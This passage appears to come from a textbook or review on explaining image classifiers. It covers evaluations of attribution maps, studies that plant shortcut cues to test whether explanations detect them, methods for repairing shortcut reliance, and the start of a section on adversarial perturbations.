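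Retraining gets the network used to the altered pictures, but it also produces a different network from the one the map was meant to explain. Suppose a network recognises horses by a copyright tag, and a faithful map highlights the tag. ROAR would cover the tag in every picture, and the new network would learn to recognise the animal instead. Accuracy would hardly fall, so the faithful map would get a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the new network is a different model and that redundant features can hide each other's importance. They argue that when accuracy does fall, the original network very likely used what they removed.

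Hooker and colleagues' own check on artificial data shows that the features a model relies on can differ from those that carry information about the label. Only 4 of the 16 features carried such information, and all 16 shared a source of noise. When the 12 uninformative features were removed first, the original model's accuracy fell quickly, while retrained models stayed accurate until the informative features began to be removed. The original model did rely on the 12 features, which are suppressors: the best weighted sum uses them to cancel noise in the other 4. The test without retraining detected this reliance, though Hooker and colleagues treat the early fall in accuracy as a mistake by that test. ROAR measures a property of the data, namely how much information about the label the remaining pixels contain.

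ROAR can also give a heat map a better score after a change that has nothing to do with the network. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred finished heat maps without using the classifier or the picture. Blurring can't add information about the classifier, yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. This is probably because blurred maps lead to the removal of solid patches, which are harder to fill in from their surroundings than scattered pixels. On a set of bird photographs, networks retrained with a random half of the pixels missing were right 71% of the time, compared with 28% when one random rectangle of the same total area was missing. ROAD, a later variant meant to fix some of ROAR's problems, gave blurred maps better results in 78 of 81 comparisons.

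### What attribution scores cannot guarantee

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines what can validly be inferred from the scores of methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and Shapley values. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the picture and the baseline. It is linear if, when the network adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone.

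A single feature is enough to show the idea behind the proof. Suppose the feature's value is 1 and its baseline is 0. Completeness then requires its score to be $f(1)-f(0)$. The table gives the outputs of three networks, each of which is linear between the values shown.

| | Output at 0 | At 0.9 | At 1 | At 1.1 | Score | Effect of raising the feature slightly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | Output rises |
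| Network B | 0 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | Output falls |
| Network C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | None |

The score is 1 in all three cases, so nobody could use it to predict whether the output will move or in which direction. The plain gradient distinguishes the cases because its values are 1, −1 and 0.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove the general version under two assumptions. The baseline must lie at least partly outside the range of changes that the user is asking about, as a black image usually does. The family of possible networks must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the picture with a simple piecewise linear function elsewhere, which ReLU networks of moderate size can do. Now take any rule that looks only at the scores and decides between two kinds of behaviour, such as "the output depends on this feature" and "it does not". Its sensitivity is the lowest chance, over all networks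 where the output depends on the feature, that the rule detects this. Its specificity is the lowest chance, over all networks where it doesn't, that the rule reports no dependence. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity}\leq 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Randomly answering "depends" 30% of the time gives a sensitivity of 30% and a specificity of 70%, which already reaches this limit. No rule based on the scores can guarantee a better result.

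This result concerns the worst case, and ordinary training may rarely produce anything like network B. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested trained networks on digits, clothing and CIFAR-10. They changed single pixels by up to 10% of their range and checked whether the scores predicted the effect. Integrated gradients and Shapley values did about as well as guessing, but so did the gradient and LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover. People who use heat maps usually care about whole regions, which this experiment didn't test.

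The theorem proves less than Sarpong and Commey suggest when they summarise it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. The gradient is still reliable for small enough changes, most methods are correct for linear models, and anyone can test how a change affects the output by running the network on altered pictures. Bilodeau and colleagues assume that the output can't change faster than the input and ask whether changing a pixel by up to 5% can move the output by 1%. By their formula, five random trials would detect this 92% of the time, without false alarms. A watermark of ten pixels that can all vary independently would require about 20,000 runs, although testing only what happens when the watermark is erased takes one.

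*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no feature ranking meant to hold for more than one network can be faithful, stable and complete when features are correlated. If one network relies more on the mane and an equally accurate one relies more on the legs, a single ranking can't be right about both. The theorem doesn't rule out a faithful ranking for each network separately.

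### Predicting the effect of a change

A recent definition builds these lessons in. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, call an explanation faithful only with respect to a stated set of interventions, and set two conditions. The first, agreement, is that the explanation's scores predict the effect of each intervention to within a tolerance $\xi$:

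$$|\Delta s-\widehat{\Delta s}|\leq\xi$$

Here $\Delta s$ is the change the intervention causes in the model's output score, and $\widehat{\Delta s}$ is the change the explanation implies. The second condition, validity, is that training has prepared the model for the altered inputs. If a map implies that covering the snow will lower the "wolf" score by 3 and the score actually falls by 2.8, the explanation meets the first condition at a tolerance of 0.5. It meets the second only if the network has learned to handle pictures with covered regions.

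Madsen and colleagues wrote the definition for language models, but it also applies to image classifiers. The table lists what each kind of explanation could predict and what the network's training would have to include.

| Explanation | Change whose effect it could predict | Training needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | A very small change to the pixels | Slightly altered pictures |
| Integrated gradients | Replacing the whole picture with the baseline | Baseline images |
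| Occlusion | Covering one region | Pictures with one region covered |
| LIME | Covering any combination of regions, if its weighted sum fits well | Pictures with random combinations covered |
| Concept bottleneck | Changing the value of a named concept | Concept values across the same range |

Grad-CAM is missing because it discards negative values, and the scores that remain don't correspond to any definite change in the output. Occlusion meets the first condition almost trivially, since each score is the measured effect of covering that region. It can still fail when two regions are covered at once, as in the earlier example of the classifier that accepts either a mane or legs.

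LIME on a network trained with randomly covered regions is probably the most practical candidate for ordinary photographs. The user can test LIME's weighted sum on combinations of regions that weren't used to fit it, and report the error. The masks in training have to resemble those in the explanation. Blanking a random 20% of pixels during training, as Carter and colleagues did, probably wouldn't prepare a network for a picture with the whole horse covered. Training with masks also produces a new network, so any guarantee applies to that network, not to the classifier people were already using.

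A concept bottleneck is a network that first estimates named concepts, such as stripes or hooves, and then computes the label from those estimates alone, often as a weighted sum. If stripes have a weight of 3 in the zebra score, lowering their value from 0.9 to 0.4 lowers the score by exactly 1.5. The weight predicts this effect perfectly, but the intervention changes a number inside the network, not the picture. A concept's name can also be an incomplete description of what its value measures, a problem Madsen and colleagues discuss as concept leakage. If the value for "stripes" also rises when there is dry grass in the background, the explanation still correctly predicts the effect of changing that value, but a person who reads the name will think the grass played no part.

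## Tests of explanations on models with planted shortcuts

A faithful explanation predicts how a network's output will respond to a stated change. People who use heat maps often hope for more than that. They want the map to reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected, as happened with the copyright tag on the horse photographs. For this to work, four things have to be true:

1. The classifier relies on a cue that it shouldn't use.
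2. The explanation marks the cue.
3. The explanation would not have marked the cue if the classifier didn't rely on it.
4. A person who doesn't know about the cue will notice the mark and understand it.

The best-known successes leave some of these questions open. The heat maps of Lapuschkin and colleagues marked the tag for their Fisher vector classifier but not for their neural network. This suggests that the method doesn't mark every tag, but the maps might have differed because the two classifiers had completely different designs. The snow in the wolf and husky experiment was so obvious that the result is weak evidence about cues that people don't already suspect.

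Researchers can test all four conditions with a planted shortcut, a cue they add to the training pictures of one class so that they know what the network relies on. They can also train another network without the shortcut and give it pictures that contain the cue, to see whether the explanation marks the cue anyway.

### Tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted three cues: a hospital's initials in the corner, vertical stripes, and a blurred background. The three tasks were estimating a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and telling ten breeds of dog apart. In the hand X-rays, for example, they added the initials only to the training images of children before puberty.

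Training on such pictures doesn't guarantee that a network will use the cue, so they measured its reliance with a spurious score. They took pictures without the cue that the network did not assign to the class $c$ that the cue had accompanied in training. They then added the cue and counted how often the label changed to $c$. If $x$ is the original picture and $x^{+}$ the same picture with the cue, the score is

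$$\text{spurious score}=P\big(f(x^{+})=c\;\big|\;f(x)\neq c\big)$$

If adding the tag to 200 X-rays changes 180 of the labels to "before puberty", the score is 0.9. The researchers counted a network as relying on the shortcut if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every cue and class. The score directly tests reliance as defined here, because only the cue changes. However, these thresholds mean that the study compares only extremes. A real shortcut that changes a third of the labels would be serious, but a network that relied on it would fall into neither group.

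To compare heat maps, Adebayo and colleagues used the structural similarity index, which measures how alike two images look and equals 1 for identical images. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. They made four comparisons:

- **Detection**: the shortcut network's map for a picture with the cue, against an ideal map that marks only the cue. A high score is good.
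- **Cause for concern**: the shortcut network's map for a picture without the cue, against the normal network's map. A high score is bad, because nothing in the map would make a user suspicious.
- **False alarm**: the normal network's map for a picture with the cue, against the shortcut network's map. A high score is bad.
- **False alarm against the ideal**: the normal network's map for a picture with the cue, against the map that marks only the cue. A high score is bad.

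The table gives the results for the tag on hand X-rays. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of a picture.

| Method | Detection | Cause for concern | False alarm | False alarm against the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

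All four methods marked the tag when the network relied on it, but they also marked it to a considerable extent when the network did not. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the randomisation test, had the best detection score and the worst false alarms. On the dog pictures, the normal network's gradient maps were slightly more similar to the ideal tag-only map (0.76) than the shortcut network's were (0.71), so someone who saw only the maps could not have told which network relied on the tag.

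The paper concludes from the cause-for-concern scores that the maps give no warning when the pictures don't contain the tag. Scores of 0.35 to 0.39 don't clearly support this, since they mean the two networks' maps looked rather different. But the maps of two normal networks with different random starts would also differ, and the score doesn't measure how much. A user normally has only one network to inspect, so a difference between networks helps only if the map looks wrong without a comparison.

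The methods did much worse with the blurred background. Detection scores fell to between 0.13 and 0.21 for the hand X-rays and stayed at or below 0.35 on the other tasks. These figures are less certain than those for the tag, because another table in the paper's appendix gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison on hand X-rays. Low scores would still be plausible, because a blur has no edges of its own for a map to outline and covers a large area that a user might take for ordinary background.

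### Concept scores and influential training pictures

Adebayo and colleagues also tested concept activation vectors, which measure how a class score responds to a concept that a person has named. For the hand X-rays, the concepts were the planted cues and six regions that radiologists check, such as the wrist and the finger joints. When the researchers tested the tag or the stripes as a concept, the concept scores separated the shortcut networks from the normal ones, with fewer false alarms than heat maps gave. The scores did not reveal the blur even when the researchers tested for it. When they used only the six medical concepts, a statistical test found no difference between the networks, so a radiologist who checked only those concepts would have had no warning of the tag.

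A program can propose concepts by cutting pictures into segments and grouping similar segments. The researchers tried several segmentation algorithms, but these isolated the tag in only 25% of the pictures examined and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

Even an explanation that names the right concept may not show how much the network relies on it. *Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) compared concept scores with the effect of blacking out the part of the picture that showed the concept. The rank correlation between the two was 0.19 to 0.32 for three networks trained on photographs of faces, and 0.03 to 0.12 for photographs of everyday scenes. The study planted no cue, and a blacked-out region can itself disturb a network, so the low correlations don't prove that the concept scores were wrong, but they do show that the scores often fail to predict the effect of removing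 the concept.

Influence functions, which rank training pictures by their effect on an output, gave a useful signal only when the test picture contained the cue. In those cases, the top-ranked training pictures for a shortcut network tended to contain the cue too. A common quality measure for these rankings is the share of top-ranked training pictures from the test picture's class. This share was higher for the shortcut networks than for the normal ones, so the measure made the faulty networks look better.

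### What 200 people concluded from the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether people notice what the explanations show by asking 200 participants to judge dog-breed classifiers. About half had trained a machine learning model. The researchers told one randomly chosen group that the classifiers might rely on irrelevant cues and did not tell the other group this. Participants saw either the labels alone or the labels with one kind of explanation, then rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

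| Shown with the labels | Normal network, not told | Normal network, told | Shortcut network, not told | Shortcut network, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A median below 3 would mean that most participants were inclined to reject the classifier. This happened only when people had concept scores and had been warned to look for irrelevant cues. Heat maps did not lead people to reject the shortcut network, even with the warning.

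Even among people who had no warning, all three kinds of explanation lowered the median rating of the shortcut network from 4 to 3, and the paper reports these results as statistically significant. With SmoothGrad and concept scores, the normal network kept its rating of 4, so people distinguished the two networks to some extent. Influential training pictures lowered both ratings, so they did not help people tell the networks apart. Medians on a five-point scale are coarse, and some of the results are hard to explain. For example, people who had the warning but no explanations rated the shortcut network higher than the normal one.

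Based on these results, the paper gives advice for a user who already suspects that a classifier relies on a visible cue. To confirm the suspicion, the user should make heat maps for pictures that contain the cue, and for the class that it is supposed to favour. The paper notes that in 2021 Zhou and co-workers, using a different experimental design, had also found heat maps ineffective for cues that people can't easily see.

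### A trained detector in place of the person

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the explanations contain more information about shortcuts than these measures show. They first objected that heat maps, concept scores and lists of training pictures each need a different similarity function, so nobody can compare the numbers across methods. The numbers can be hard to interpret even for heat maps alone. Artificial heat maps that they made from random noise scored 0.965 for detection, close to the 1.000 of a perfect map.

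They replaced the human user with a second classifier, the detector, which receives an explanation and decides whether the network behind it relies on the shortcut:

1. Train 100 networks on pictures with the planted cue and 100 on pictures without it, each from a different random start.
2. Use 70 networks of each kind to produce explanations, and train the detector to tell the two kinds apart.
3. Produce explanations for new pictures with the remaining 30 networks of each kind.
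4. Measure the share of these explanations that the detector assigns to the right kind of network.

Guessing would give 50%, whatever the type of explanation. The idea comes from information theory. Let $P_1$ be the distribution of explanations from shortcut networks and $P_0$ the distribution from normal ones. For a detector that makes the best possible use of the explanations, the average loss in bits is

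$$\text{loss}=1-D_{JS}(P_1,P_0)$$

where $D_{JS}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 1 if they never overlap. Real detectors fall short of the best possible one, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead of the loss. On the artificial maps, the detector was right 82% of the time with perfect maps, 70% with noisy ones and 51% with pure noise.

They then tested real explanations of networks that classify simple computer-drawn shapes. The planted cues were a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe and random noise over the whole picture.

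| Dataset and cue | Integrated gradients | Influential training pictures | Extracted concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat shapes, square | 79.9% | 88.7% | 71.5% |
| Flat shapes, stripe | 83.1% | 88.1% | 70.7% |
| Flat shapes, noise | 71.7% | 79.5% | 74.4% |
| 3D scenes, square | 100% | 67.5% | 59.5% |
| 3D scenes, stripe | 99.6% | 86.7% | 72.0% |
| 3D scenes, noise | 98.7% | 70.3% | 56.9% |

The detector did better than guessing in every test. Most surprisingly, it was right for at least 98% of the heat maps for pictures of 3D scenes that did not contain the cue and did not belong to the class it had accompanied. Cardozo and colleagues could see no obvious sign of the shortcut in these maps. An ideal map, which marks the cue when it is present and otherwise the object, would be the same for both networks on such pictures. The detector must therefore have used something other than a mark on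 the cue. Perhaps networks that can rely on an easy cue for one class also learn the shapes of the other classes slightly differently.

The reply's title claims that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts, but this result supports that claim only in a limited sense. Training the detector didn't require a description of the cue, but it did require explanations from 70 networks that relied on the cue and 70 that didn't. Someone with a single network and an unknown shortcut has nothing to train such a detector on. A detector trained on squares and stripes that also worked for watermarks would be more useful. The problem found in the user study remains for a person looking at one heat map.

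### Cats, dogs and a watermark

A heat map may mark a planted cue simply because the cue is conspicuous. Clark and colleagues examined this possibility with the watermarked images of cats and dogs described earlier. They trained networks in three settings, in which the watermark was informative (more common on dogs), uninformative (equally common on both animals) or absent from the training images.

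Clark and colleagues made two copies of each of 1,440 test pictures, identical except that one had the watermark. They then made heat maps of both copies with five methods: integrated gradients, two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), gradient SHAP (which uses gradients to approximate Shapley values), and deconvolution (an older relative of guided backpropagation). For comparison, they also used an edge filter and the raw pixel values as "maps" that ignore the network.

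For each map they divided the average score of the watermark's pixels by the average over the whole picture. If $W$ is the set of pixels that the watermark covers, $N$ the number of pixels in the picture and $a_j$ the size of the score at pixel $j$, ignoring its sign, the relative importance of the watermark is

$$RIW=\frac{\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{j\in W}a_j}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}a_j}$$

A value of 2 means that a watermark pixel gets twice the score of an average pixel. If heat maps show what a network has learned, the value should be much higher in the informative setting than in the other two. If the maps instead respond to conspicuous structures, the value should depend mainly on whether the test picture has a watermark. The table gives the averages for cat pictures with the watermark.

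| Method | Informative in training | Uninformative in training | Absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP, epsilon rule | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP, alpha-beta rule | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |
| Edge filter | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| Raw pixel values | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

Without the watermark, the five methods scored the same area between 0.99 and 1.24. The watermark therefore stood out in the maps for all the networks, most of all for those trained without it. The edge filter, which does not use any network, produced values in the same range.

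The researchers also calculated how much of the variation in these scores each factor explains. Across all three settings, the presence of the watermark in the test picture explained 45% to 67%, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been informative in training explained only 2% to 3%. The difference between the two kinds of network was statistically clear and in the expected direction for every method, but far too small to tell from a single map which kind had produced it. Placing the watermark at random positions gave similar results.

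Training explained more of the variation (8% to 31%) when the calculation included the networks trained without watermarks. But this doesn't help a user looking for shortcuts, because these networks could not have learned one and still gave the watermark the highest scores.

Those high scores may still have been faithful. The networks trained without watermarks had an AUROC of 0.90 on clean pictures and 0.87 when half the pictures of each animal had a watermark. The watermark therefore affected their outputs, perhaps because it was unfamiliar or covered part of the animal. By the definition used here, the networks relied on it to some degree, and a faithful heat map should show that. Clark and colleagues ask whether heat maps mark features that are informative about the label, which is a different requirement from faithfulness.

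The comparison between the informative and uninformative settings is harder to dismiss. The networks from the uninformative setting ranked the pictures about equally well with or without watermarks, even if they were using the watermark as a suppressor. The AUROC of the networks from the informative setting fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped predicting the label. Despite this large difference in behaviour, integrated gradients produced similar values for the two settings, 1.89 and 1.72.

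### The same pictures with inverted colour values

A watermark is both bright and full of edges. To find out which of these raises its score, Clark and colleagues inverted the colour encoding, so that 0 meant brightest and 1 meant darkest, and trained new networks on the inverted numbers. The pictures contained the same information, and the networks performed almost as before. The edge filter gives the same result on both encodings, because it measures the size of a difference and ignores its direction. The inversion changed only the raw values, giving the watermark's pixels lower numbers than their surroundings.

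The watermark now lowered the area's score in all three settings with gradient SHAP and the epsilon version of LRP. With integrated gradients, it lowered the score in two settings and made no visible difference in the third. Deconvolution and the alpha-beta version of LRP still gave the watermark more weight, which suggests that they respond mainly to edges. The two versions of LRP therefore gave opposite results for the same networks and pictures.

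The formula for integrated gradients explains how this can happen. It multiplies a pixel's average derivative by the pixel's value minus a baseline value, usually zero. Suppose a watermark pixel has the value 0.9 and an average derivative of 0.02. Its score is 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018. In the inverted encoding the pixel has the value 0.1, and a network that responds to the picture in the same way has a derivative of −0.02. The score is then −0.002, one ninth of the size. It changes because a baseline of zero now means white instead of black.

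A second experiment changed the lightness of whole pictures. The task was to tell animals from vehicles, and in the informative setting half of the animal pictures were darker than normal and half of the vehicle pictures were lighter. Networks trained on these pictures had an AUROC of 0.97, but only 0.64 when lightness no longer predicted the class. The researchers stored each picture as hue, lightness and saturation, so they could measure how much of a map's total score went to lightness. Four of the five methods gave lightness more weight in light pictures and less in dark ones, regardless of what the network had learned. Only deconvolution gave lightness extra weight in both dark and light pictures, and it did so only for networks trained in the informative setting, as a method for finding shortcuts should.

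Clark and colleagues suspect that some well-known successes of heat maps have the same cause. Brain lesions, for example, often stand out in a scan, so a map that tends to highlight conspicuous structures would mark them even if the network used something else. The researchers recommend new tests in which the informative features blend into the image.

Their own tests covered only one kind of small convolutional network, with each method at its default settings, and did not include Grad-CAM, LIME, occlusion or the plain gradient. They also ignored the signs of the scores, which might have distinguished the settings. In a map for "dog", the watermark should get mostly positive scores if the network treats it as a sign of a dog, but might get a mixture of positive and negative scores if the network merely corrects for it. The 2% to 3% also depends on how strong the planted shortcut was. The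 training setting might have explained more if every dog and no cat had a watermark.

### Maps that did follow a planted cue

In an experiment from the 2026 textbook, Birchfield tested such a perfect shortcut with two methods that the watermark study did not use. A small network learned to tell cats from cars in CIFAR-10 pictures. A second network learned from the same pictures, but with a white square of 5 by 5 pixels in the top left corner of every car picture.

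The normal network correctly classified 86.5% of clean test pictures and 83.5% of pictures with the square. The shortcut network correctly classified 63% of the clean pictures and 98% of those with the square. Birchfield then recorded how often the highest point of a heat map fell inside the square's area, which covers 2.4% of the picture.

| Network | Test pictures | Gradient | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
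| Normal | With square | 0% | 0% |
| Shortcut | With square | 96% | 100% |
| Shortcut | Without square | 56% | 92% |

As a control, the experiment also tested a normal network on pictures with the same cue, and neither method wrongly reported that this network relied on it. This control matters because a white square in a corner is conspicuous, and it shows that conspicuousness alone can't explain why the methods gave different results for the two networks.

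In the last row, Grad-CAM usually pointed to the corner even when it contained nothing unusual. That is reasonable for a network whose label depends on whether the corner is white, and it could alert a user who has no picture with the square. In the watermark study, by contrast, the area had nearly normal scores whenever the watermark was missing, even for networks that relied on the watermark. The difference may come from the methods, since the gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a pixel and doesn't multiply this by the pixel's value.

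The textbook example compares only one pair of networks, and the shortcut worked for every training picture, so the network trained with it could classify those pictures without learning anything else. The measure also records only the highest point of each map. If a normal network's map gave the square a strong but second-highest score, the measure would count 0%, though a user would probably notice the square. This may partly explain why Adebayo and colleagues, who compared entire maps, found false alarms with the plain gradient.

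The segment tables of Hinns and Martens and the training-picture maps of Bacha and George also reflected the strength of a planted cue, but each experiment compared many pictures or several networks. Training evidently does affect the maps, but the effect can be too weak to see in one map of one network when the cue is conspicuous and only partly reliable.

### Repairing a network as a test

Another way to judge an explanation is to use it to repair the network. If removing what the explanation identified as the shortcut improves the network's performance on pictures where the shortcut fails, the explanation was useful, regardless of its similarity scores.

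Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five repair methods, three of them based on explanations. They chose difficult conditions that resemble those in medicine. There were few training pictures, and the cue almost always matched the label, including in the validation pictures, which engineers use to choose a method's settings. Four of the five methods need group labels, which record each picture's class and whether it contains the cue.

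The two methods without explanations rely on reweighting the groups. Deep feature reweighting is the method of Kirichenko and colleagues described earlier, which retrains only the final layer on a set with equal numbers from every group. The smallest group limits the size of this set. If only ten watermarked cats are available, the balanced set can contain no more than ten pictures from each of the four groups. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, keeps all the pictures but replaces the average loss with the loss of the group that is doing worst:

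$$\min_f\;\max_g\;\frac{1}{|S_g|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S_g}\text{loss}\big(f(x),y\big)$$

If the average loss is 0.1 on watermarked dogs and 2.0 on watermarked cats, training concentrates on the watermarked cats until another group has a higher average loss. But if a group has very few pictures, a network can memorise them.

Two of the methods based on explanations use a concept vector for the cue. Because the usual vector from a linear classifier can point in a misleading direction, Delzer and Bender favour a version that Pahde and co-workers proposed, which measures how each activation varies with the presence of the cue, $q$:

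$$v=\frac{\text{cov}(a,q)}{\text{var}(q)}$$

In the earlier example with stripes, the linear classifier gave the direction (1, −1). The covariance formula gives (1, 0), which is correct because adding stripes changes only the first activation.

Projective class artifact compensation (P-ClArC) uses the vector to remove the cue from the network's activations. It measures how far the activations $a$ extend along $v$ and resets this to the average for pictures without the cue, $z$. If $v$ has length 1, the new activations are

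$$a'=a-(v\cdot a-v\cdot z)\,v$$

This takes little computing and may need no further training, but it can also remove useful features. Suppose the watermark's direction is (0.6, 0.8), the average activation without it is zero, and the activation for pointed ears is (0, 1). The formula turns (0, 1) into (−0.48, 0.36), which removes most of the evidence for ears. The method works well only if the directions of the cue and the useful features are nearly at right angles.

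A gentler version, right-reason class artifact compensation (RR-ClArC), leaves the activations alone and continues training with an added penalty:

$$\text{loss}=\text{classification loss}+\lambda\,\big(\nabla_a s_c\cdot v\big)^2$$

The term in brackets is the rate at which the class score changes as the activations move towards the cue. If it is 0.4, the penalty is 0.16λ, which the network can reduce by becoming less sensitive to the cue. An engineer can apply the penalty to only some classes, which helps when a feature is a shortcut for one class and a sensible feature for another.

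Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) uses altered pictures instead of a vector:

1. A generative model alters each training picture slightly until the network's label changes.
2. A teacher, who may be a human expert, looks at the altered picture and decides whether its true class has changed.
3. If it hasn't, the alteration must have used a shortcut. The picture goes into the training set with its original label.
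4. The network trains on the enlarged set, and the process can start again.

For example, a network trained to recognise smiles may have come to associate smiling with a stronger watermark. The generative model might then strengthen the watermark on a serious face until the network labels it "smiling". The teacher labels the face as not smiling, so the picture becomes a training example of a serious face with a strong watermark, which the original data lacked. The method needs no group labels and can work even when the cue matched the label in every training picture.

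Delzer and Bender found that the methods based on explanations generally did better than the two that reweight groups, and that CFKD improved performance most consistently. Bender also led the development of CFKD, so a replication by other researchers would be valuable. Unlike the other methods, CFKD receives new examples, because the teacher supplies a correct judgement about every altered picture. Group DRO, for instance, relies on the few unusual pictures in the original data. Some of CFKD's benefit may come from this extra information and not from the explanation itself.

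The success of the two concept-vector methods is weaker evidence that explanations can discover a shortcut, because their vectors come from group labels, and someone who can supply those already knows the cue. Delzer and Bender therefore ran every method that needs group labels twice, once with the true labels and once with labels derived from spectral relevance analysis, which sorts heat maps into groups. In an easy case, where half of the handwritten zeros were red and all other digits were white, the maps formed two clear groups, one for colour and one for shape. With more complex features and very small groups, the analysis did not reliably find the right groups, which limits the usefulness of any repair that depends on it.

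Successful grouping doesn't prove that the heat maps are faithful, because it only requires them to look different for pictures with and without the cue. The watermark study suggests that they often will, even for a network that has learned nothing from the watermark. A person or a further test still has to establish that the network relies on the cue.

The lack of unusual pictures also makes it hard to tell whether a repair has worked. Engineers choose settings such as λ by testing the repaired network on validation pictures. When only a handful of these break the link between cue and label, a single picture can determine by chance which setting looks best. For CFKD, Bender and co-workers proposed a measure that doesn't need such pictures: the share of altered pictures for which the teacher agrees that the class has changed. If the teacher agrees with 50 of 200 alterations before the repair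 and 180 afterwards, the share rises from 25% to 90%. The measure depends on the quality of both the teacher and the alterations. For example, a shortcut that the generative model never changes can't lower the share.

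## Adversarial perturbations and confident errors

The networks in those tests learned their shortcuts from cues in their training pictures. An attacker can also change the label a trained network gives a picture by altering the picture so slightly that people usually don't notice. Researchers call the alteration an adversarial perturbation and the altered picture an adversarial example.

Let $x$ be a correctly labelled picture, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, and let $f(x)$ be the network's label. A change $\delta$ is an adversarial perturbation of size $\epsilon$ if

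$$f(x+\delta)\neq f(x)\quad\text{and}\quad|\delta_j|\leq\epsilon\ \text{ for every } j$$

The altered values must also stay between 0 and 1. The definition includes a size limit because otherwise painting a ship over a horse would count as an adversarial perturbation. A common limit is 8/255, which lets the attacker brighten or darken each colour value by at most 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital picture. Some researchers instead limit the overall length of the change, $\sqrt{\sum_j\delta_j^2}$.

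Networks also make mistakes on other unusual pictures, and it helps to keep these apart.

| Picture | Where it comes from | What people see |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | Someone uses the network to compute a small change | The original object |
| Noisy picture | Someone adds random changes without consulting the network | The original object, perhaps with some grain |
| Natural hard image | Someone collects unaltered photographs that networks get wrong, as in the test set ImageNet-A | A real object, often in an odd pose or setting |
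| Unrecognisable image | Someone draws random pixels, or searches for a pattern that the network labels confidently | Static or an abstract pattern |

### Ostriches and a panda

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) discovered the effect in neural networks and described it in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They chose a wrong label and searched by computer for the smallest change to a picture that would produce it. The search succeeded for every picture they tried. In one set of examples, AlexNet labelled the altered photographs "ostrich", although they looked the same as the originals. The average distortion was 0.0065 on a scale of pixel values from 0 to 1, or less than 2 of the 255 steps.

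Random noise of a similar size has almost no effect on the labels. In one small network trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, adversarial perturbations with an average size of 0.065 made every label wrong, while random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors. Even when Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise that the digits were hardly readable, about half the labels were still right. They concluded that adversarial examples lie in rare "pockets" that random sampling seldom finds.

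The best-known example is a photograph of a panda from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After a change of about one brightness step per colour value, it labelled the picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such errors don't require a complicated network, because a simple weighted sum has the same weakness. They rejected the idea that the errors are confined to rare pockets of possible inputs.

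### Many small changes that add up

Take a linear model that chooses between two classes. Let $s$ be the lead of the wrong class over the right one:

$$s=\sum_j w_jx_j+b$$

With two classes, softmax gives the wrong class a probability of $1/(1+e^{-s})$. Adding $\delta$ to the picture changes the lead by $\sum_jw_j\delta_j$. An attacker who may change each input by at most $\epsilon$ gets the largest increase by raising every input that has a positive weight and lowering every input that has a negative one:

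$$\delta_j=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_j),\qquad \Delta s=\epsilon\sum_j|w_j|=\epsilon\,m\,n$$

Here $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ is the average size of a weight, ignoring its sign.

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. If the average weight is 0.001 and the limit is 8/255, the lead rises by 150,528 × 0.001 × 8/255 = 4.7. If the model originally gave the wrong class a probability of 12%, which corresponds to a lead of −2.0, the lead rises to 2.7 and the probability to 94%. The change is this large because all 150,528 contributions, though tiny, have the same sign.

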